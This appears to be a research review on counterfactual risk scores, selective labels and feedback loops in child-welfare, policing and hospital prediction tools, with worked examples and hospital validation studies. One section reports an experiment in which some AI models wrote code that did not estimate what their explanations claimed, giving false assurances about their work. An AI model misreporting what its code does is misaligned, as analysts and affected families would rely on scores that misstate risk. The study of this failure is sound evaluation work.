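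The doubly robust test relies on the same assumptions as the corrected model, so it is not independent evidence. A better check is whether each model gave high scores to children whom courts later placed outside the home, an outcome that neither model was trained to predict. The corrected model's AUC for placement was 0.62, while the ordinary model's was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. If staff had screened in the highest-scoring half of calls, they would have included 73% of the placed children using the corrected model and just over half using the ordinary one.

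This is good evidence that the problem is real and that the correction helps. The ordinary model probably fails partly because people are less likely to report a child's parents again once the child is in foster care. The corrected model still scores far below the 0.76 that version 2 of the county's tool achieved by training on placement directly.

### Facts that never reach the data

Ignorability is the hardest assumption to defend. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes how hotline workers hear the caller and also see the county's records. Suppose 2,000 families have identical records, but half the callers describe something alarming and the data do not show which. Workers screen in 90% of the alarming calls and 10% of the mild ones, and the help that follows halves the risk.

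| | Alarming calls | Mild calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Harm rate without help | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Screened out | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmed after being screened out | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Harmed after being screened in | 180 | 5 | 185 |

The true risk without help is 25%. A model trained only on screened-out calls estimates it at 13%, because the families that workers left alone were mostly the safer ones. An ordinary model trained on all the calls would estimate 16%, so the correction makes the error worse here. A corrected score will understate risk more when workers are better at spotting danger from facts outside the data.

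Coston and colleagues had some protection against this because their data included the type of allegation and the workers' ratings of risk and danger. They think assuming ignorability may be reasonable with that much information, but acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption. Liu and colleagues give a family's demeanour as an example of information that a frontline worker might act on but a database might lack.

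Sometimes the historical data contain a fact that the tool cannot use when it calculates a new score. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) deals with this situation, in which allegations and race influenced past screening but were not available to the model as predictors. The developer first predicts outcomes using all the facts, then averages those predictions over everyone with the same permitted facts. In the example, the first step gives 40% for alarming calls and 10% for mild ones, and the second gives the correct 25%. On Allegheny data, this method was more accurate than simply training on the investigated cases at predicting which families the county would offer services after an investigation. Version 2 of the county's tool uses allegations as predictors, which reduces the problem, but a category such as "neglect" leaves out most of what a caller says.

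Facts missing from the data can also hide a failure of overlap. If workers always investigate when a caller mentions a broken bone, no screened-out case shows what happens to such a child without help, and weighting cannot supply that information. If the records omit the broken bone, overlap will still seem secure, because half of the 2,000 families were not investigated. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption because the cases people find easiest to decide never appear among those with the needed label.

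Coston and colleagues answer that a developer can drop cases in which the decision is nearly certain, because nobody needs a score for them. That is fair when the developer can identify those cases from the data, as with the reports that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate. Estimates can also be unreliable when untreated cases are rare but not absent. If only one family in a hundred went without help, that family counts a hundred times, so a single unusual case can greatly change the estimate. Recording more facts makes ignorability more plausible, but it also divides people into finer groups, some of which may contain no untreated cases.

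Consistency fails if "screened out" covers different treatments. A worker who is uneasy about a call but closes it might ring the child's school or give the caller the number of a family support centre. If the database records only that the worker closed the call, the outcome of that informal help will look like the outcome of no help. Workers are most likely to give such help when a call worries them, so this too makes risky families look safe.

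When decision makers know more than the data contain, a precise estimate usually requires a further assumption. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, instead let the analyst state how much cases with the same record might differ, and then calculate a range. In the example, an analyst might assume that, without help, the screened-in families' risk could be up to 30 percentage points higher than the screened-out families' risk. The estimate then becomes 13% to 28%, which includes the true value but may be too wide to rank families. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains a range in this situation, and obtains a single estimate only by assuming ignorability and overlap.

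Differences between workers can narrow the range. If calls are assigned to workers at random and one worker closes far more of them than another, the lenient worker's closed calls show what happens to some of the families that the strict worker would have investigated. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) instead uses agreement between workers, combining their decisions with recorded outcomes to make a new label. In simulations of hotline screening, the method beat the alternatives except in the situation where it is known to fail. It is a sensible way to use what workers know, although they can be wrong even when they agree.

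### The wrong label stays wrong

The corrected model still predicts Y, whatever Y records. If Y is medical spending, the model predicts what patients would spend without extra care, not how ill they are. In the health data that Zhang and Coston used, a synthetic version of the Obermeyer data, only about 0.9% of records belonged to patients in the care programme. Leaving those records out of the training data would hardly change the scores or their racial bias.

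Allegheny County's choice of label shows that an outcome that is easier to correct for past decisions can be further from the intended harm. Anyone can report a child again whether or not staff investigated the first call, so a developer can estimate the chance of re-referral without an investigation. The same estimate isn't possible for placement, which normally requires an investigation, and Coston and colleagues chose re-referral for this reason. But the county had dropped re-referral because it was less closely linked to serious abuse and neglect.

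The county's developers trained on screened-in calls, so they estimated the chance of removal if staff investigate, E[Y(1) | X]. This estimate is a reasonable guide to where an investigation would uncover something serious, but it does not measure the danger of closing the call. A family also counts as low-risk if the services that followed an investigation worked so well that nobody had to remove the child.

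### Asking AI models to write the score

Developers increasingly have AI models write their code, which may or may not account for the effect of earlier decisions on the recorded outcome. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a data set, ten sample rows and a request for code. In the child-welfare version, they requested code to predict re-referral in order to "inform future screening decisions". They mentioned in the data description that screened-in families had received an investigation and services. In the other versions, they requested predictions of patients' medical costs and jobseekers' earnings.

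Each request had seven versions, which gave different amounts of guidance. Each model answered every version 30 times for each data set, making 9,240 answers. The table shows the share of answers whose code estimated the outcome without intervention, for six models tested in August 2026 and five newer ones tested in September.

| Guidance | Models | Child welfare | Health | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
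| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Plain description of how help may change outcomes | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Plain description of how help may change outcomes | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and procedure | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because economists have used that data set for decades to study this problem. For the newer models, a few plain sentences about the purpose of the score and the possible effect of screening were enough, without any statistics. The danger is greatest when the analyst has not thought of the problem either, and so does not mention it.

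Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers. It gave credit for code that trained only on people without the intervention or weighted those people correctly. It also accepted code that trained on everyone with the decision as an input and then set that input to "no intervention" for every prediction. One researcher scored samples by hand and agreed with the AI judge about the code in all 250 answers sampled from the older models and 170 of 171 from the newer ones. Nobody ran the code, so the scores measure whether the method was suitable, not whether the predictions were accurate.

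The judge also checked whether each explanation recognised that past help distorts the outcomes. Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers recognised the problem in words but did not fix it in code, compared with 40% in health and 14% in employment. GPT-6 Astra described the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare answers and fixed it in none, while Claude Opus 5.5 described it in all 30 and fixed it in 24.

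Of the 86 child-welfare answers with the mismatch, 63 included a warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without intervention. An analyst who read the warning could ask for a correction, but one who only ran the code would get a score that made families look safe when they had been successfully helped. False assurances were rarer. When the older models received a plain-language description of the setting, about 8% of their answers were presented as estimating the right quantity while the code did something else or the explanation misdescribed it. For the newer models, the figure was 0.15%.

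The experiment did not include human developers, so it cannot show whether AI models handle the problem worse than the people who would otherwise write the code. The near-perfect results with full guidance are also weak evidence that a real score would be valid, because the researchers gave credit for methods that work only if their assumptions hold. When the researchers told the newer models to train only on screened-out calls, all 150 child-welfare answers did so, but only 54 named any assumption the method requires, and 29 of those came from Claude Opus 5.5.

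## How acting on a score changes the labels used to retrain it

An agency's decisions distort labels even where no score exists. Once the agency adopts a preventive risk score, the score influences those decisions. Developers need to retrain it from time to time because populations, laws and services change, but the newest records date from when staff were already acting on the old version. The old score has therefore affected the labels used to train the new one, which researchers call a feedback loop.

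Acting on a score can create two opposite feedback loops. In a detection loop, visits prompted by high scores make staff more likely to notice harm, so the resulting records seem to confirm the scores. In a prevention loop, the visits prevent harm, so people with high scores come to look safe and the retrained model directs help away from them.

### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose Groups A and B each contain 1,000 families, and 10% of the families in each suffer the harm. The agency records 60% of the harm in families it visits and 20% in families it doesn't, and it never records harm that did not happen. Out of habit, it visits 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. For now, visits only detect harm and do not prevent any. If v is the share of a group that the agency visits, the group's recorded rate is

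10% · [0.6v + 0.2(1 − v)] = 2% + 4% · v

A model trained on these records ranks Group A higher, so the agency moves 200 visits there from Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 10% |
| Visited before the score | 50% | 30% |
| Recorded rate before the score | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Visited after the score | 70% | 10% |
| Recorded rate after the score | 4.8% | 2.4% |

The gap in recorded rates has tripled, although the two groups are equally at risk. A developer who checked the score against the new records would find its ranking confirmed. Nobody visits 90 of the harmed families in Group B, up from 70.

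The loop's effect on visits depends on how strongly the agency responds to the score. If it always gives the higher-ranked group as many visits as possible, Group A ends up with all 800. If it instead divides the visits in proportion to recorded rates, Group A gets 444 in the next round and 420 in the one after, and the split approaches 400 each. The gap shrinks under the proportional rule because the agency learns of some harm without a visit.

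Now suppose a visit also prevents a share p of the harm. The recorded rate becomes 6% · (1 − p) among visited families and remains 2% among unvisited families. The two rates are equal when p is 2/3, and when p is higher, the visited families look safer.

| Share of harm that a visit prevents | Recorded rate, visited | Recorded rate, unvisited | Group A, 50% visited | Group B, 30% visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
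| 0 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| 1/2 | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 2/3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4/5 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

When visits prevent half the harm, visited families still have a higher recorded rate than unvisited families, so an agency that judged its visits by these records might conclude that the visits don't help. When visits prevent four fifths of the harm, the retrained model ranks Group B above Group A. If the agency then moves most of its visits to Group B, the next set of records will make Group A look riskier again.

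Visited families look safer once p, the share of harm a visit prevents, exceeds 1 − d₀/d₁, where d₀ is the detection rate without a visit and d₁ the rate with one. We can use this threshold to predict roughly which loop a label will produce. Courts rarely remove a child whose family nobody has investigated, so d₀ is close to zero for placement, and a detection loop is likely unless investigations prevent nearly all the harm. Hospitals record emergency admissions whether or not a family doctor acted on a score beforehand, so d₀ and d₁ are about equal, and almost any successful prevention will make the patients who got help look safer.

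### How one percentage point can attract every patrol

Police forces that use software to decide where to patrol face an extreme form of the detection loop, because officers find crimes only where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, where each colour stands for an area and each ball for a recorded incident. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends an officer to the area with that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

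If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start, so it does not reveal that the rates are equal. Even a slight difference in crime rates makes the outcome worse. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one area and an 11% chance in the other, the second area eventually gets every visit, although it has only 52% of the crime.

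The feedback loop weakens considerably when the data include crimes that residents report without a patrol present. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two Oakland neighbourhoods, using estimates of drug use as the true crime rate. If patrols were proportional to crime, the neighbourhood with more crime would receive 56.7% of them. Its share rose to 100% when the model was updated only with crimes that officers had discovered. When residents' reports had equal weight, their formula gives about 60%. A child protection hotline weakens the loop in a similar way, because teachers and neighbours still call about families that nobody has visited.

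The urn model also leads to a correction, which is to discard a larger share of incidents from areas that police visit more often. If police spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in the other, the analyst discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. Alternatively, the analyst can keep every incident and divide the count by the visit rate. In the example of the families, visits uncover 30 harmed families in Group A and 18 in Group B. Dividing by the visit rates of 0.5 and 0.3 gives 60 for each group, which correctly shows equal risk. In the Oakland simulations, discarding incidents moved patrols close to the right split. It did so even when PredPol, a commercial policing program, replaced the urn, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy.

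This correction is attractive because the agency can filter the data without changing the model. But it requires a visit rate for each kind of case, and it works only if visits within a group are unrelated to harm. Ensign and colleagues also assume that patrols do not deter crime, so their model has no prevention loop, and that both discovered and reported incidents track true crime rates. They warn that the correction may fail if the incidents do not track those rates.

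### A stable model may not be a good one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the data that result when an agency uses a model with settings θ. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce would leave it unchanged:

θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

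A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of any model when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

One of their examples shows how the two differ. A person has a feature x, which is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that an outcome will occur with probability 1/2 + θx. The true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is how strongly a prediction pushes the outcome towards itself. Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and θ starts at 0. Each round of retraining sets the new θ to 0.2 + 0.2 times the old one, so θ goes to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and approaches 0.25. At θ = 0.25, the model predicts 75% for people with x = +1 and the outcome occurs in 75% of them, so retraining no longer changes the model.

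The optimal θ is μ / (1 − 2ε), or 0.33. This model predicts 83% for the same people, and the outcome occurs in 77%. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because more extreme outcomes are easier to predict. A 2023 review by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes learning, in which a model finds existing patterns, from steering, in which its predictions change the outcomes. If the outcome here were child abuse, the "optimal" model would have achieved part of its accuracy by causing more abuse in the high-risk group. The definitions of "stable" and "optimal" don't include the welfare of the people scored, so a model that is good in the ordinary sense need not meet either definition.

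Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a stable model if the data change only a little when the model changes and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even when retraining settles, the resulting model can have the largest error of any possible model, with each model measured on the data it produces.

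In the newest result, *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that suitably regularised retraining can converge even when the model strongly influences the outcome, provided that the data contain a "stable signal", roughly a pattern that persists whatever model is in use. This is only partly reassuring for a preventive risk score, because the persistent pattern could be a real difference in harm or a lasting difference in how often teachers and police officers report different families.

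### Retraining a score that works

Prevention loops are the subject of Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. When a developer fits the original score, it estimates E[Y | X], the risk under ordinary practice. A developer who later fits a new one to recent records estimates

E[Y | X, do(old score)]

which is the risk when staff can see the old score and act on it. The developer then takes the old score away and puts the new one in its place, so the new score describes conditions that no longer exist. Liley and colleagues call this naive updating. Their simplest illustration is flu vaccination. If a risk assessment leads most people to get vaccinated, flu becomes rare, and a new assessment based on those records could suggest that vaccination is unnecessary.

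If a higher score leads to more help, and help lowers risk, then a higher score in one version of the model leads to a lower score in the next. Exactly one value would stay the same after retraining. Successive scores approach that value if staff increase help gradually as the score rises, but end up alternating between a high value and a low one if staff increase it steeply.

The stable value can be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) considers a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors scale treatment to the score, the score might settle at 30%. The patient then gets milder treatment than a 50% risk would justify, and the risk stays at 30%. Retraining may also never reach a stable value. Suppose doctors treat fully at a score of 50% and not at all at 10%. The first score is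 50%, treatment cuts the risk to 10%, and the retrained score is 10%. Doctors then stop treating, and the risk returns to 50%.

An agency that monitors only accuracy could easily mistake the effects of successful intervention for a failing model. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated doctors who acted on a published hospital model's warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured AUC fell as the doctors acted more often and more effectively, even though the model had not changed. In a further simulation, treating an extra 16% of patients made the share of correct warnings look about 65% lower than it was, which could lead a hospital to abandon a useful model.

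It is a mistake to keep a harmful model because it remains accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have low predicted survival, so they no longer receive it, even though their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumours, so the model's AUC stays the same or improves.

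Retraining can make a self-fulfilling prediction permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds an artificial lung from anyone below 10%, so these patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. This loop is less of a danger for preventive public scores, because they usually direct help towards people at high risk, except where an agency decides that some cases are hopeless.

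Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show what a change in AUC means in a simple setting with one yes-or-no feature. If nobody was treated before and high-risk people now are, a falling AUC indicates benefit and a rising one indicates harm. If everyone was treated before and only high-risk people still are, the meanings are reversed. They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after an agency starts using it, it has made no difference to outcomes. The agency either treats the same people as before or has changed treatment only for people on whom it has no effect.

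These results assume that the records capture the outcome equally well whatever the agency does. Suppose the agency in the families example used to visit nobody but now visits high-risk families, and the visits prevent half the harm. Those families' recorded rate would rise from 2% to 3%. The AUC would probably rise too, and the rule would wrongly classify the visits as harmful. An agency has to know how visits affect detection before it can interpret a change in accuracy.

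### Loops in scores that agencies actually use

The results so far come from simulations or from proofs about simplified settings. One example is the drift reported in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), where decisions raised or lowered the chance of an outcome by 20%. After roughly 10,000 rounds, a model that began without bias had developed errors of about 0.2, in opposite directions for two groups. These results show that feedback loops are possible and what causes them, but they can't show how large the loops are in a real county or health service.

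Published studies of public programmes mostly measure only whether acting on a score changes the recorded outcome. In the Northampton trial, access to a child protection score raised placements, the first step of a detection loop. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A dropout score retrained on the students it helped would therefore underestimate the risk of dropping out without advice. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed a public score from its use, through changed records and a retrained model, to different decisions.

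Some scores may barely influence the outcome they predict. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, used nearly a decade of data to evaluate a system that tells schools across Wisconsin which pupils may drop out. According to Liu and colleagues, the results suggested weak or no effects on pupils' success. When acting on a score prevents few dropouts, it changes few of the labels used to retrain the score. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that predictions about people always influence outcomes, which seems too strong given the Wisconsin results.

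The dates of the training data show whether a feedback loop could have affected a score. Version 2 of Allegheny County's hotline tool was trained on calls made up to July 2014, with two years of follow-up, so its labels were complete just before the county began using a score in August 2016. A version trained on more recent calls would include labels that the score could have affected.

The county's updated housing score was trained partly on assessments made while the county was already using the earlier version. Training only on people who did not receive housing removes the direct effect of housing on the labels, but people who scored high and still did not receive it may be unusual, for instance because they were hard to reach. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that people who received a score but no treatment cannot replace a group that was never scored.

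Scotland's SPARRA score is a clear case of a national score exposed to naive updating. Version 4 was trained on records from 2013 to 2018, when family doctors could already see version 3 scores. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, most of the records that the developers excluded belonged to people without a version 3 score. The training data therefore contained no unscored group for estimating the old score's effect.

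Any such effect may be small, since doctors can do only so much to prevent admissions. The developers also took a model trained at a single date in 2014, tested it on data up to 2017, and found no significant loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that the model does not need frequent retraining. It is weak evidence against a loop, because version 3 was in use throughout and a constant effect on admissions would not have shown up as a decline in accuracy. Public Health Scotland used version 3 from 2013 to 2023 without retraining it, which left very few opportunities for a loop.

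### Safeguards and what they cost

The easiest safeguard is to leave a score unchanged for years, but the score becomes less accurate as conditions change. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping a holdout group, a random set of people for whom nobody calculates a score. Staff treat this group according to ordinary practice, and developers train the next version of the score only on the group's records.

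The cost falls mainly on the people in the group, who lose whatever benefit the score brings. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost for a population of N people, of whom n are held out, as

k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n)

where k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n people. A larger holdout group makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one.

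Suppose that 100,000 people are eligible, that a perfect score would prevent one harm per 100 people, and that a score trained on n people allows 1/n more harms per person than a perfect one. The holdout group that minimizes total harm then has about 3,160 people. Going without the score leads to about 32 extra harms in that group, and inaccurate scores lead to about 31 among everyone else. Quadrupling the eligible population only doubles the best size for the group, so this safeguard suits a state or a national health service better than a small county.

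Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using a holdout group can be more ethical than not using one, because without it everyone gets a less accurate score. They prove that, for large populations, never updating the score or updating it naively gives worse overall results than using a holdout group. Their proof assumes that the benefit of a score depends directly on its accuracy, which is doubtful where staff ignore the score or have little help to offer. Ansari and colleagues object that withholding a score puts patients at risk once doctors rely on it. This objection is weaker for a hotline, where trained staff still make a decision on calls without a score.

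A holdout group stops the loop from getting worse, but it does not remove the bias that existed before the score. If staff follow their old habits in the holdout group, they will visit 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. The recorded rates will again be 4.0% and 3.2%, so the new model will still rank Group A higher.

An agency can also record whom it acted on, what it did and why. Developers need these facts to estimate what would have happened without intervention or to correct for unequal visit rates. Ansari and colleagues recover a model's true accuracy by estimating separately how much the model changed treatment and how much the treatment changed outcomes. Their method worked well in simulations, but, like the corrections for past decisions, it relies on ignorability. If staff record a visit to a family but not the reason for it, a developer can't tell whether a high score or an alarming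 call prompted it. Recording reasons takes staff time on every case, and busy workers may tick whichever box is quickest.

Random visits provide better evidence. The agency could randomly choose which families to visit among those just above and just below the cut-off. Little is lost by doing this, because these are the families for whom it is least sure whether a visit is worthwhile. But the results apply only to families near the cut-off. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which describes a prototype for sorting complaints to New York City, proposes escalating a random sample of low-priority complaints as well. This would reveal problems in neighbourhoods that the system has stopped checking, but many of the visits would find nothing.

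Where a lottery is unacceptable, researchers can use regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, explain the method with a study of patients whose blood test results were close to the level at which doctors usually order a scan. The method costs almost nothing if the agency applies its cut-off fairly consistently. Feedback can spoil this comparison too. *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2026) considers hospital scores that are recalculated throughout a stay. Researchers sometimes classify patients by their highest score, but an alert changes a patient's care and therefore the later scores. The same problem would arise for families with several hotline calls,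 and using the score from the first call would avoid it.

Even with a perfect lottery, an agency cannot separate detection from prevention if it judges the result by its own records. When visits prevent two thirds of the harm in the example, visited and unvisited families both have a recorded rate of 2%, so visits would appear to achieve nothing. Labels from outside the agency, such as injuries treated in hospital, solve this as long as a visit does not make a hospital record more likely. Using them requires data-sharing agreements, and serious injuries are rare and can take years to accumulate.

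A visit that prevents an injury also keeps it out of the hospital's records, so an outside label does not end the prevention loop. The best protection is to train the new score on hospital injuries in a holdout group, which combines the two safeguards. Few agencies are large enough to do this with severe injuries alone, but a smaller one could use a lottery and hospital records to measure how many injuries its visits prevent.

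## Checking a label against independent records of harm

Few agencies have enough records of hospital injuries to train a score, but many have enough to check one. In external validation, a researcher links each person's score to records another institution made for its own purposes, then compares how often harm appears in those records among people with high and low scores. If a child protection score predicts only what caseworkers and judges do, children with high scores should have no more injuries than the rest. The audit of the health spending score was similar, but used diagnoses and blood tests instead of injuries.

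Hospital records also miss some harm and record some that did not occur. When the rates of these errors are the same for everyone, they hide part of the difference in harm between high and low scorers. When the rates vary with the score, the records can show a difference that does not exist. The table gives an example of each case, for a hospital that wrongly records harm for 0.1% of unharmed children.

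| | High scorers suffer more harm | Hospital notices more harm among high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm among high scorers | 20% | 10% |
| Harm among low scorers | 5% | 10% |
| Share of harm recorded, high scorers | 10% | 20% |
| Share of harm recorded, low scorers | 10% | 5% |
| Recorded rate, high scorers | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Recorded rate, low scorers | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A researcher with only the recorded rates could not tell these cases apart. A negative control, an outcome that the score should not predict, can help. Maltreatment does not cause childhood cancer, so if high scorers also have more hospital visits for cancer, something other than maltreatment explains those extra visits. Their families may use that hospital more, or their records may be easier to match. But a negative control can reveal only errors that also affect the record of harm. Cancer visits would not reveal that doctors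 are quicker to suspect abuse in some families, because that suspicion does not affect a cancer diagnosis.

### The Allegheny hospital studies

The developers of Allegheny County's hotline score first compared it with hospital records before the county had used it for a year. The county's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) describes how a third party matched children by name, date of birth and social security number. Of 64,371 children named in reports, about a quarter had an emergency department visit or a hospital stay at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh between 2002 and 2015.

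Among children with a placement score of 20, 3.14% had a hospital visit for a physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those who scored 1, a 17-fold difference. For accidental falls, the figures were 5.25% and 3.79%, a 1.4-fold difference. This contrast suggests that greater hospital use alone does not explain the gap in assault visits, although falls are an imperfect negative control because poor supervision can cause them.

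These figures use the highest score a child ever received, even if it came after the injury. An injury can prompt a doctor to call the hotline, and a child with ten calls has ten chances to score 20. The developers separately compared scores from the two years before a hospital visit. These averaged 15.0 for children treated after an assault and 12.0 for those treated after a fall, so the pattern does not depend entirely on calls that followed the injury. The assault codes also cover fights between teenagers, which have little to do with danger at home.

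The best-known check appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in August 2020 and covered 47,305 children. It compared children in the top 5% of scores with those in the bottom half.

| Hospital visit or stay | Top 5%, per 100 children | Bottom half, per 100 children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The scores had no association with cancer. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) describes the results as particularly significant because the developers wanted to predict harm and used placement only as a proxy. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the developers, says in the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Study in JAMA Pediatrics confirms the value of predictive risk modelling* (2020) that the study settles "a longstanding debate about child removal as a 'proxy' for future harm".

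The study refutes the claim that the score predicts nothing except agency behaviour. Caseworkers don't decide whether a child arrives at hospital with a broken arm, and a threefold difference in injuries of any kind is hard to explain by doctors' suspicions about abuse. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) objects that the agency would probably intervene once it considered a family high-risk, which could confound the association. The scores themselves prompted no interventions during the study, because the hospital records end in December 2015, eight months before staff saw their first score, but staff did act on their own judgement. The study understates how well the score identifies danger if their help prevented injuries in the most worrying families, and overstates it if their investigations led to medical examinations that uncovered old injuries.

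The ratios are large, but abuse injuries were rare even in the top group, where 98 of every 100 children had none on record. The bottom half had a tenth of the top 5%'s injury rate but ten times as many children, so the two groups contained about the same number of children with an abuse injury. The score is useful for deciding whom to look at first, but a low score is not evidence that a child is safe.

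### Odds ratios by race, and an awkward result for cancer

The 2019 report on version 2 of the tool gives less favorable figures. Vaithianathan and colleagues compared hospital visits after the call for children in calls that met the county's high-risk rule and children in all other calls. The table shows odds ratios with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio of 1 means no association.

| Children | Any injury | Injury from abuse | Suicide attempt or self-harm | Cancer |
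|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.73 (1.67–1.80) | 1.46 (1.34–1.59) | 1.71 (1.48–1.97) | 1.23 (0.95–1.61) |
| Black | 1.41 (1.35–1.48) | 1.23 (1.10–1.37) | 1.30 (1.05–1.60) | 0.90 (0.61–1.32) |
| Non-Black | 1.89 (1.79–2.00) | 1.60 (1.41–1.83) | 2.23 (1.83–2.72) | 1.68 (1.16–2.43) |

The 2020 study and the 2019 report both used children from the same county and records from the same hospital, but for abuse injuries the study found a tenfold difference and the report found an odds ratio of 1.46. Much of the gap probably comes from how they grouped the children. The 2020 study left out the 45% of children whose scores fell between its two groups. The 2019 report included everyone, so a child who scored 17 counted among the lower-risk cases, and a high scorer's low-scoring siblings counted as high-risk. The smaller figure better reflects the distinction staff see on the screen.

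Vaithianathan and colleagues concluded that the tool accurately identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". Their table does not support the word "only", because the association was stronger for injuries of any kind than for injuries from abuse.

Across all children, the interval for cancer, the negative control, includes 1, but it also includes 1.46, so the data do not rule out that the score is as closely related to cancer as to abuse. Among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than for abuse injuries, and its interval excludes 1.

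Chance could explain this result, since the table contains 12 odds ratios and each additional comparison makes an accidental finding more likely. The interval for non-Black children implies a p-value of about 0.006. That is below the threshold of 0.017 that corrects for the three cancer comparisons, but slightly above the threshold of 0.004 that corrects for all 12.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the result because the table counts some children more than once. Its 82,211 records, one for each child in each call, cover only 46,507 children. A child with leukaemia who is the subject of four calls counts four times. Unless the analysis allowed for this repetition, the intervals are too narrow, and a few such children could have produced the result because childhood cancer is so rare.

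Other explanations would also matter for the injury results. High-scoring non-Black families may be more likely than other non-Black families to use this hospital, or easier to match to its records. Cancer could also raise a child's score, because nurses who see a family every week may report missed appointments, and the model uses earlier allegations of medical neglect as an input.

The cancer result shows that the injury results for non-Black children may reflect something besides maltreatment, but not how much. The score may still be useful for these children. A researcher could assume that this extra factor affects cancer and abuse injuries equally and divide one odds ratio by the other. That gives 0.95 for non-Black children and 1.37 for Black children, which reverses the apparent ranking. But the intervals are roughly 0.6 to 1.4 and 0.9 to 2.0, respectively, so the data cannot establish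 either ranking. The 2020 study found no cancer association for all children together, but there could still be one in a subgroup.

The developers interpret the racial difference as a sign that the tool is particularly sensitive to the risk facing White children, who may therefore be getting too little protection. Odds ratios cannot establish this, because they compare high and low scorers within a group. Suppose that injury rates are 2% and 1% for high and low scorers in one group, and 4.5% and 3% in another. The first group has the larger odds ratio, but the second has higher injury rates at both score levels. To find out whether White children get too little protection, the developers would need to compare the injury rates of Black and White children with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with illness.

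### Deaths in New Zealand and injuries in San Diego

Deaths are a stronger test than injuries because they are much less likely to go unrecorded. In *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein (2018) trained a model on children born in New Zealand in 2010 to predict a confirmed finding of maltreatment. They then scored the 60,006 children born in 2011. Children with scores in the top 10% were 4.8 times as likely as the others to die between the ages of one month and one year, and twice as likely to need hospital treatment for an injury.

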